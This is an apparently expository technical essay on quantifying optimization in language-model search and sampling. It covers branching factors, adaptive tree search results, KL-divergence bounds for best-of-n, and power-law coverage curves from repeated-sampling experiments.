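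Deeper search helps a program pick better moves. When Hair gave an engine called Gaviota 1,000 positions, it chose the same move at depth 2 as at depth 14 in only 30.6 percent of them. But the improvement can look small when measured in bits. Suppose each position has 35 legal moves, and a shallow search finds the best move half the time and the second best otherwise. The best move scores log₂(35), or 5.1 bits, and the second best scores log₂(35/2), or 4.1 bits. The shallow search therefore averages 4.6 bits per move, only half a bit less than a perfect player, even though it misses the best move half the time.

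The ceiling of 5.1 bits applies only if the default policy picks each move with equal probability. If the base policy would play the best move once in a thousand times, finding that move counts as about 10 bits of optimization.

Counting bits over the outcome of the game can give a very different answer from counting them over the moves. Over 40 moves, the ceilings add up to about 205 bits. If the opponent's replies are fixed and only one sequence of 40 moves wins, random play would win once in 35⁴⁰ games, so a win is also worth 205 bits. But if the opponent is so weak that random play wins half the time, a program that finds the best move at every turn still scores 205 bits over its moves while its win is worth 1 bit, because most of its precision made no difference to the result.

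Counting over moves measures how accurately a program chooses, but measuring what its choices achieve requires counting over outcomes. Elo ratings depend only on outcomes, which is why half a bit per move can correspond to a large gap in rating.

### The branching factor of a language model

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Meta's Llama 3 models choose each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a single choice could carry up to 17 bits against a uniform default. But nearly all of those tokens would be nonsense at any given point, and the model gives them almost no probability, so the number of options is not very informative.

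Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead calculate how many plausible next tokens there are on average. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H / N)

where N is the number of tokens in the output and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole outputs, in nats. Entropy measures how uncertain the output is. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, B would be 4. If it always chose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, B would be 1.38, because the second option is there but seldom matters.

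There are too many possible outputs to list, so B is estimated from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, the estimate uses the entropy at each step. For long ones, it uses the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer.

They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Aligned models generally had a branching factor 2 to 5 times lower. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, for example 1.2 for an aligned model and 12 for its base model. In both kinds of model, the branching factor tended to fall as the answer went on.

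Even a small branching factor can allow many outputs, because it compounds with each token. A factor of 1.2 over 500 tokens corresponds to 1.2⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁹, equally likely outputs, though many of them will differ only in wording.

This branching factor describes the base policy before any search begins. It has little in common with the effective branching factor of a chess engine except the formula for a tree. A fall from 12 to 1.2 removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty per token, but that isn't 3.3 bits of optimization power, because the probability may have become concentrated on bad answers. For example, a model that replied "no" to every question would have a branching factor of 1.

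The branching factor is relevant to where a search should branch. Yang and colleagues took answers from a reasoning model, kept the first 25 or 200 tokens, and had the model write new continuations. Accuracy dropped substantially, and they advise branching early, while the factor is still high. The drop is puzzling, because a model that continues its own text under the same settings should produce answers as good on average as the originals. Something else must have differed, perhaps the sampling settings or the way the original answers were chosen, so the experiment is weak evidence against branching late.

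### Wider or deeper?

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) popularized tree search over a language model's partial answers, with a width the programmer set in advance. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) let the search set its own width. In their method, adaptive-branching Monte Carlo tree search, every node is a complete answer with a score, such as the share of test cases a program passes. At each node, the search can go wider by generating another answer from there, or go deeper by moving to an existing answer below it and trying to improve that one.

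To choose among options, the search keeps a probability distribution for the score each would produce, draws one random value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. It often picks options that have scored well, and sometimes picks ones it has little data on. The two extremes of such a search are drawing only independent answers (all width) and repeatedly revising a single answer (all depth).

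*Wider or Deeper?* compares the methods at an equal budget of 128 generated answers per problem. These are the success rates, in percent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of programming problems and on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI:

| Search | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers (width only) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| Repeated revision (depth only) | 37.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
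| Standard tree search, five new answers per expansion | 36.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| Adaptive branching | 38.9 | 40.6 | 12.3 |

The best search shape depends on the task. Pure width did best on ARC-AGI, with pure depth far behind, but the two tied on LiveCodeBench. In a separate test on three machine-learning competitions, pure depth did best on a materials prediction task, and adaptive branching did best on the other two. Adaptive branching had the best average rank overall, mainly because it never did badly.

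Adaptive branching seems to have an advantage over independent sampling at larger budgets. With DeepSeek-V3 on ARC-AGI, it kept improving up to 512 answers, while independent sampling began to level off. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a similar pattern on the harder ARC-AGI-2, with a limit of 250 calls to OpenAI's o4-mini. Independent sampling produced at least one correct answer on 23 percent of the 120 tasks, and adaptive branching did so on 27.5 percent. The difference, about five tasks, became clear only after some 50 calls.

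The advantage can disappear with small budgets. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave each search 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem. On the hardest problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adaptive branching averaged 32.6 percent and independent sampling averaged 42.7 percent. The search had only a reward model's scores to guide it, which were nearly all-or-nothing. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that adaptive branching needs richer feedback and more computation.

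Their own method makes the shape of the tree depend on how much of the budget is left. Let ρ be the remaining share, which starts at 1 and falls to 0. The search multiplies the bonus for neglected branches by ρ, so the bonus fades away. It scores the option of opening a new branch as

μ + ρσ²

where μ is the average score of the existing branches at that node and σ² is their variance. Early on, disagreement among the branches is a reason to add another. Near the end it counts for almost nothing, and the search also favours deeper nodes, so that it finishes answers instead of starting new ones.

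This wide-then-deep search averaged 43.4 percent in the same test, barely ahead of independent sampling. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it led more clearly, by 79.8 percent to 76.5. Standard tree search scored 39.0 percent with the smaller model and 75.8 with the larger one. The budgets covered only the tokens that the model wrote, not the reward model's computation, so the tree searches used somewhat more compute than the comparison suggests.

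Miyamoto and colleagues also counted the finished answers in the trees. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the Llama model and 30,000 tokens, standard search produced about 916 answers, of which 144 were correct. Their method produced about 899, of which 414 were correct. Yet it solved only about one more of the 60 problems. Neither the number of branches nor the number of correct answers came close to predicting how many problems were solved.

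### Branching on the four tests

Results do not consistently improve as any of these counts increases. Widening the search helped on ARC-AGI, but in chess a narrower search usually wins because it can go deeper. The wide-then-deep search has no single width because its branching changes as it uses its budget.

Models with the same branching factor can also differ in strength. Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.31 for both the base version of Llama-3-70B and the aligned version of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the same science and mathematics questions. The larger model answered 78 percent correctly and the smaller one 63 percent. Models from different families are even harder to compare, because a model that splits text into longer tokens tends to have a lower branching factor.

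Different trees can have the same branching factor. Suppose one model chooses between two tokens at the first step and two at the second, while another chooses among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both can produce four outputs in two steps, so both have a branching factor of 2. But a search that branches only at the second step would have no alternatives to compare in the second model.

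Unlike search depth, these factors reflect some of the work done before the query. A chess engine's effective branching factor reflects its programmers' work on ordering and pruning moves, but not the quality of its evaluation function. A language model's output branching factor reflects its training. Yang and colleagues measured this factor on story writing for one sequence of models. It fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example responses, and to 2.17 after further training on people's preferences. The drop shows that training made the stories less varied, but it doesn't measure whether they improved.

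Waste can inflate every version of the branching factor. In the tree with moves A, B and C, the worst ordering makes alpha-beta search evaluate all nine positions instead of five, and the search still plays B. Replacing the start of a language model's text with random tokens sharply raises its branching factor. A search that opens ten branches and gets the same answer in each has a width of ten but only one answer to choose from.

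## How much selection do n samples provide?

Best-of-n builds no tree, so the obvious count of its effort is n, the number of answers it draws before keeping the best. The method is simple enough that one can also calculate how far it moves a system from its base policy. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For a base policy p and a changed policy q, it is

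D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In other words, take an answer from the changed policy, work out how many times likelier it is than under the base policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a base policy gets a yes-or-no question right half the time and a changed policy gets it right 90 percent of the time. The right answer is 1.8 times as likely under the changed policy and the wrong one 0.2 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero, but Yudkowsky's score for a single outcome can still be many bits after one lucky draw from the base policy.

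### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

An answer's percentile u, between 0 and 1, is the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, a single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer at percentile u exactly n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is in a single draw. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives this ratio in a more general setting.

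With n = 100, the very best answer becomes 100 times as likely. Only answers above about the 95th percentile become more likely, and an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 340 times less likely.

The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the answers that best-of-n selects, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence in nats is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of n samples provides 0.28 bits of selection for 2 samples, 2.6 for 16, 6.5 for 250 and 8.5 for 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about one bit, and the total stays about 1.4 bits below log₂ n because only the top answer becomes a full n times as likely.

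Reward models are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and researchers who study them often use this number to measure how hard a system optimizes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it as the degree of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots results against it for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

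### Why it is only an upper bound

The derivation assumes that no answers tie and that no single answer has a noticeable probability, but real models often violate both assumptions. A model asked for the capital of France will write "Paris" repeatedly, and the extra copies give the selector nothing new to choose from. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for a model with finitely many possible answers, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the bound to tied scores and showed that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each answer has its own score.

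The simplest example from Beirami and colleagues is a fair coin, where heads scores 1 and tails scores 0. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips come up tails. Heads starts with a probability of one half, so selection can at most double it. The divergence therefore can't exceed 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.5 bits for 1,000 flips.

The formula's error depends on how often answers repeat. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. When δ is one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats for 100 samples and at most 2 nats for 1,000. If the best answer has probability ε, the error grows without limit once n is much larger than 1/ε.

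The true divergence can also grow in jumps, while the formula rises smoothly. In another of their examples, the best of five possible answers has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At 20 samples, best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common answers, and the divergence is about 2 bits. It is still about 2 bits at 100 samples, but reaches 8.2 bits at 10,000, when the rare answer has probably been sampled, and levels off at 13.3 bits as n increases further.

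Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate, which uses the probability ε that the base policy gives to the selected answer. Write a for (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws all miss that answer. The estimate in nats is

a · [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/ε )

The new formula would give the exact divergence if the selected answer were the best possible one and every other answer had negligible probability. When nε is small, it reduces to the old formula, and when nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε). It never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

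Another test used Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For the question about the capital of France, the old formula was loose even at around 20 samples, while the new estimate stayed close to a tighter bound. The prompts were hand-picked, so the test illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

A variant called soft best-of-n separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. As n grows, the result approaches a fixed target policy that depends on β. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that its divergence from the base policy never exceeds the target's, however many samples the system draws. Past a certain point, drawing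 more samples hardly changes how strongly the system selects.

Phan and colleagues also estimate the divergence from the scores alone. Their estimate is log n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities, averaged over repeated batches. This average is never below the true divergence and exceeds the target's divergence by at most one bit.

### Right-or-wrong answers

Tied scores matter even when no two samples have the same text. A model may be able to phrase a correct solution in a million ways, each with a tiny probability, but a checker gives them all the same score.

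Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, and a perfect selector returns a randomly chosen correct answer whenever the samples contain one. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches 1, and each correct answer becomes at most five times as likely as before. The divergence therefore can't exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

| Samples | Chance of a correct answer | Actual divergence (bits) | Formula (bits) |
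|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 2.21 | 2.95 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 2.32 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 2.32 | 8.52 |

After about 20 samples, further samples add almost no selection, and the formula keeps rising only because n does. The estimate from Beirami and colleagues has the same problem if ε is the probability of the exact wording, because their analysis assumes untied scores. It gives the right limit if all the correct answers count as one outcome with ε = 0.2. The estimate from Phan and colleagues needs no such adjustment. If 20 of 100 samples are correct and the selector chooses evenly among them, it gives log₂(100/20), which is again 2.3 bits.

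A system with a reliable checker can draw answers until one passes instead of fixing n in advance, a method that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. Here that takes five draws on average and produces a divergence of exactly log₂ 5. Best-of-100 takes twenty times as many draws and produces practically the same distribution of answers.

### Equal bits, unequal improvement

The formula is exact when scores don't tie, but it depends only on n. How much the best score improves also depends on how the scores are spread.

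If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n has no simple general formula. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for up to 100 million samples. In standard deviations above the mean, it is

(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The table compares the normal distribution with two others. One is bounded, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. All three columns give the expected best score in standard deviations above the mean.

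| Samples | Divergence (bits) | Bounded score | Normal score | Heavy-tailed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 13.9 |

At 10 samples, the three score distributions are hard to tell apart. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds 3.3 bits in every case, but it raises the best score by almost nothing when the score is bounded, by 0.7 standard deviations when it is normal, and by more than 8 when it is heavy-tailed.

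The bounded score here is the percentile, and its expected best is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues show that the same fraction limits how often best-of-n can beat a single fresh answer, counting ties as half, because the best of n + 1 independent draws has an n/(n + 1) chance of being among the first n. A system that draws 100 answers can therefore win at most 99 percent of such comparisons, and drawing 900 more raises that limit by only 0.9 points.

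For scores with tails no fatter than a normal distribution's, Mroueh proved that a policy at a divergence of K nats can improve the average score by at most

σ · √(2K)

where σ measures the spread of the scores and equals the standard deviation if they are normal. For 10, 100 and 1,000 samples, the limit is 1.7, 2.7 and 3.4 standard deviations, so best-of-n comes close to it. The limit applies to any way of changing the policy, including further training. Only fatter tails allow more, as the last column of the table shows.

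A heavy tail of scores helps only if the high scores reflect real usefulness. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the selector's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base policy. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors.

Even with light tails, a selector that learned from limited data can put a ceiling on the gain. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers is normally distributed, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the gain in true quality is at most

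σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where M is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers in the selector's training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 50, the second term is 4.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 270 samples. Drawing more than that can't raise the limit.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then recorded the highest true quality each one achieved with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and one proportional to log M explained 99.0 percent, so the results show strongly diminishing returns but don't settle the exact shape of the curve. For the larger models trained on noiseless comparisons, the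 √(log M) curve fitted significantly better.

### How many samples match a better policy?

One can also ask how many samples from the base policy it would take to match a given better policy. If the better policy is K nats from the base policy, then by the formula best-of-n reaches the same distance when n is about e^(K+1). But two policies at the same distance from the base policy can have little else in common.

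*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) addresses a closely related problem. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. Here, it would estimate the better policy's average score by drawing answers from the base policy and weighting each answer's score by its density ratio, which is how many times more likely the answer is under the better policy. The paper proves that, under a condition that large systems often meet, about e^K samples are both necessary and sufficient. A typical answer from the better policy is about e^K times more likely under that policy than under the base policy. Such answers appear about once in every e^K base samples, so a much smaller sample will probably contain none of the answers that carry most of the weight.

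The condition is that the logarithm of the density ratio stays close to its average, K. If it typically differs from K by s nats, the theorem gives the required number of samples only to within a factor of roughly e^s in either direction.

Suppose an answer has 100 independent steps. The base policy gets each step right half the time, and the better policy gets each right 90 percent of the time. Each step contributes 0.53 bits, as in the yes-or-no question, so the divergence is 53 bits, or 36.8 nats. By the theorem, this requires about 10¹⁶ samples. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats, so this estimate could be off by a factor of several hundred.

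The average can be misleading when a few answers dominate it. Suppose the better policy behaves exactly like the base policy 99 percent of the time, but otherwise gives one particular answer that the base policy produces with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The divergence is about 10 nats, which suggests about 21,000 samples. But a single sample already matches the better policy to within one percent, and no feasible number of samples would produce the rare answer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with an exact condition for estimating small probabilities. As the problem changes and n grows, the estimate becomes accurate if and only if the density ratio of an answer drawn from the target distribution, divided by n, tends to zero in probability.

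Producing one answer that could have come from the better policy is harder than estimating an average. Rejection sampling does this exactly by accepting each base sample with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, the largest ratio of any answer. It needs a small multiple of M samples. If only the divergence K is known, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that about e^(K/ε) samples are enough to get within ε of the better policy, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε. In the worst case, no selection rule does much better. For K = 2.3 nats and ε = 0.1, that is about 10 billion samples, whereas e^K is only 10.

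In practice nobody needs best-of-n to imitate the better policy, only to do as well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved guarantees for this case that depend on the density ratio. In one, the number of samples must exceed the average ratio, taken over the better policy's answers, by a logarithmic factor. The expected shortfall in quality is then at most of the order of

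(average ratio × logarithmic factor)/n + √n × (selector's error)

for scores on a fixed scale. If the largest ratio is also finite, the first term can shrink much faster, like e^(−n/M). The second term grows with n, because a larger sample gives a flawed selector more chances to pick an answer it overrates.

In the 100-step example, the average ratio is about 3 × 10²¹ and the largest is about 3 × 10²⁵, both far above the 10¹⁶ from the divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes such differences to rare, very large ratios, which dominate an average of ratios but have less effect when logarithms are taken first. A perfect selector would need only one answer with at least 90 correct steps, which the base policy produces about once in 6.5 × 10¹⁶ attempts. Guarantees based on ratios must hold for any kind of task, so they can require far more samples than a particular task needs.

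*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a version that still holds when a few ratios are extreme. It uses a threshold T that the ratio exceeds for at most half of the better policy's answers. With a perfect selector and scores from 0 to 1, 2T·log(1/ε) samples reduce the expected shortfall to ε plus the share of answers with a ratio above T.

When answers are only right or wrong, most of these conditions agree. In the example with a 20 percent chance of success, every correct answer has a ratio of 5, so the average ratio, the largest ratio and e^K are all 5. Five samples include at least one correct answer 67 percent of the time, and 21 samples do so 99 percent of the time.

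### Do samples or bits pass the four tests?

With everything else fixed, drawing more samples never lowers the selector's expected score for its choice. Mroueh shows that the whole distribution of these scores moves up. Whether the answers improve depends on the selector, and the gains soon run out if the score is bounded or only marks answers right or wrong. The sample count therefore passes the first test only with a good selector and over a limited range of n.

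The same number of samples can produce different amounts of optimization in different systems. Suppose one model answers correctly 20 percent of the time and another 1 percent, and each gets 100 samples and a perfect selector. The first then almost always succeeds, and the second succeeds 63 percent of the time. The KL divergence between selected and original answers, scored as correct or incorrect, is 2.3 bits for the first and 3.3 bits for the second, so by that measure the weaker system has been optimized more.

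The amount of selection depends just as much on what the selector can judge. In the 100-step example, suppose a checker can grade each step as the model writes it. Drawing four versions of every step and keeping a correct one raises accuracy from 50 to 94 percent per step. This generates as much text as four complete answers, but its divergence is about 66 bits, compared with at most 0.9 bits for best-of-4 on complete answers.

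Divergence is also a poor way to compare best-of-n with training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to raise its scores, produced far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same pattern. Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

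Both n and the divergence measure selection relative to the base policy, so they exclude what training achieved before the query. If further training raises a model's success rate from 20 to 80 percent, the most that perfect selection can add falls from 2.3 bits to 0.3 bits.

Duplicate samples inflate n without adding any choice, but they don't inflate the true divergence from the base policy. Selecting on an irrelevant criterion does inflate it. A system that draws 1,000 different answers and keeps the one that comes first alphabetically has moved about 8.5 bits from its base policy, and there is no reason to expect its answers to be better.

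## What have repeated-sampling experiments found?

With a perfect selector, which always picks a correct answer if any sample contains one, the value of another sample depends only on how often the base policy gets the question right. That rate varies enormously between questions, so experimenters measure results over a whole set of them. They usually report coverage, or pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. Coverage is the success rate with a perfect selector and an upper limit on the success rate with any other.

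### Coverage from one sample to 10,000

The best-known coverage curves come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used five sets of problems:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic word problems
- MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, which states problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs
- CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with test cases
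- SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real issues in software projects and checks them with the projects' own tests

"Large Language Monkeys" drew 10,000 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH, MiniF2F-MATH and CodeContests from two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It also tested smaller models on MATH and CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite it used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per issue, because each attempt is a full session of reading and editing files.

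| Model | Problems | Coverage, 1 sample | Samples | Coverage, all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% |

The 56 percent on SWE-bench Lite beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43 percent, from a system built on two stronger models. Repeated sampling does not always help. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 tries, perhaps because their training included little code.

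The 57 percent coverage of the tiny Pythia-160M on MATH should be read with caution, because only the final answer is graded and a model can reach a short number by luck in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and found it sound in 96 of them, but those answers came from a much stronger model on easier problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that checking by hand gave lower accuracy than automatic checking at every number of samples, and that false positives, which are correct answers with flawed reasoning, were more common on harder benchmarks. Some of the coverage on hard mathematics problems is therefore probably spurious.

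Drawing k samples once and looking for a correct one would give a noisy estimate of pass@k. Brown and colleagues instead drew N samples for each problem, counted the C correct ones, and averaged this formula over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain neither, so pass@3 is 53 percent. Calculating pass@3 directly from the observed success rate of 20 percent, as 1 − 0.8³, gives 49 percent, and this method's estimates are too low on average. The formula works only when k is no larger than N, the number of samples drawn.

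Coverage rose smoothly with the number of samples, often almost in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of k. Brown and colleagues fitted it with what they call an exponentiated power law,

coverage ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and set of problems. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures in the table has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. For 5 samples it gives 27 percent, and the measured figure was 29.6. If it held that far, it would reach 65 percent at 1,000 samples. Some fits were much worse, notably for the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F-MATH.

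### Problems differ in difficulty

The rise from 15.9 to 56 percent is far smaller than it would be if all the issues were equally hard. If every attempt had a 15.9 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would solve 97 percent of the issues, and the chance that an issue remained unsolved after 250 attempts would be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. In the experiment, 44 percent of the issues remained unsolved after 250 attempts.

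Those issues must be very hard for this model. If the model has a 1 percent chance of solving an issue on each attempt, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts. For 44 percent of the issues to remain unsolved, at least about 39 percent of all issues must have a success rate below 1 percent per attempt. Few of the issues have a success rate close to the 15.9 percent average.

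The same thing happens in mathematics. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the samples that Brown and colleagues had released. The smaller Llama model solves an average MATH problem in 27 percent of samples, which would give 96 percent coverage with 10 samples if every problem were equally hard. The measured coverage is 61 percent because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Its rare successes on those problems raise coverage to 98 percent with 10,000 samples.

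### Why the average follows a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the smooth curves were puzzling. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with k. Pythia models showed this exponential fall on each of 128 MATH problems, but their average failure rate across the problems followed a power law, which falls far more slowly.

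The explanation is that as k grows, the model finishes off the easier problems and the average depends more and more on the hardest ones. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the set, meaning that f(p)dp is the share of problems with a success rate between p and p + dp. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only problems with a tiny p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that f(p) behaves like A·p^(b−1) near zero, for some positive constants A and b. Substituting x = kp gives

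∫ e^(−kp) · A·p^(b−1) dp = A·k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−x) x^(b−1) dx = A·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that depends only on b. The unsolved share is a power law in k, and its exponent comes directly from the density near zero. (When coverage is close to 100 percent, the unsolved share nearly equals −log of coverage, which is the quantity in the fitted curves.) Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1).

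After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k, and probably not those whose rate is well below it. The share of unsolved problems therefore roughly follows the share with a success rate under 1/k, which shrinks as k^(−b).

The table compares three invented sets of problems. A single sample per problem solves 20 percent of each set on average. In the first set, every problem has the same success rate. In the other two, the success rate p varies across problems, with densities 4(1 − p)³ and 0.25·p^(−0.75) respectively. Both densities belong to the beta family, which researchers favour because it can take many shapes.

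| Success rates in the set | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20% | 20% | 89.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Some near zero (b = 1) | 20% | 71.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Many near zero (b = 0.25) | 20% | 49.8% | 71.4% | 83.9% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 samples cuts the unsolved share to about a tenth of its former size in the second set, but only to 56 percent of its former size in the third.

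No real benchmark can follow a power law forever. A set of 128 problems has a hardest one, and once the number of samples k is large enough for that problem, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does on a single problem. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes coverage as never falling with more samples, and as approaching 100 percent outside "a hard core of unreachable problems".

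### The slope belongs partly to the problem set

The exponent depends on the density of very hard problems, so benchmark designers can change it without changing the model. Removing every problem with a success rate below 1 percent, for example, would eliminate the power law, because the model would then have at most about a 0.004 percent chance of failing 1,000 times in a row on any remaining problem. Adding easy problems raises coverage without changing the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern.

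When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of k, models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape on the same task, shifted sideways. We would expect this if a better model multiplied the success rate p on every hard problem by the same factor. The unsolved share depends on the product kp, so doubling every small p has the same effect as doubling k. Within a family, one model might need a sixteenth as many samples as another to reach any given coverage, and that ratio is a fairer way to compare the models than the slopes of their curves.

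Difficulty also largely carries over between model families. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, 26 were solved by none of the 175 submitted systems, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5 percent of the systems.

### Forecasting coverage from a few samples

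Drawing 10,000 samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to predict pass@k at large k from its values at small k. The obvious method is to fit a line to the small-k values and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with this method. Ordinary regression assumes independent estimates with equal variances, but the estimates for different k come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. A power law also appears only at large k, so a fit to small k may reflect a term that later vanishes.

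The alternative is to estimate the distribution of success rates and calculate coverage from that. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the problems into bins by observed success rate, including a bin for problems with no successes. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth of that of line-fitting. Kazdan and colleagues showed that the wide lowest bins bias this method towards hard problems, and so towards forecasts that are too low. Their version drops the bins and finds the beta distribution that makes the observed numbers of successes and attempts most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. It also spends each new sample on the problem with the fewest successes so far, because easy problems provide no information about the tail of the distribution.

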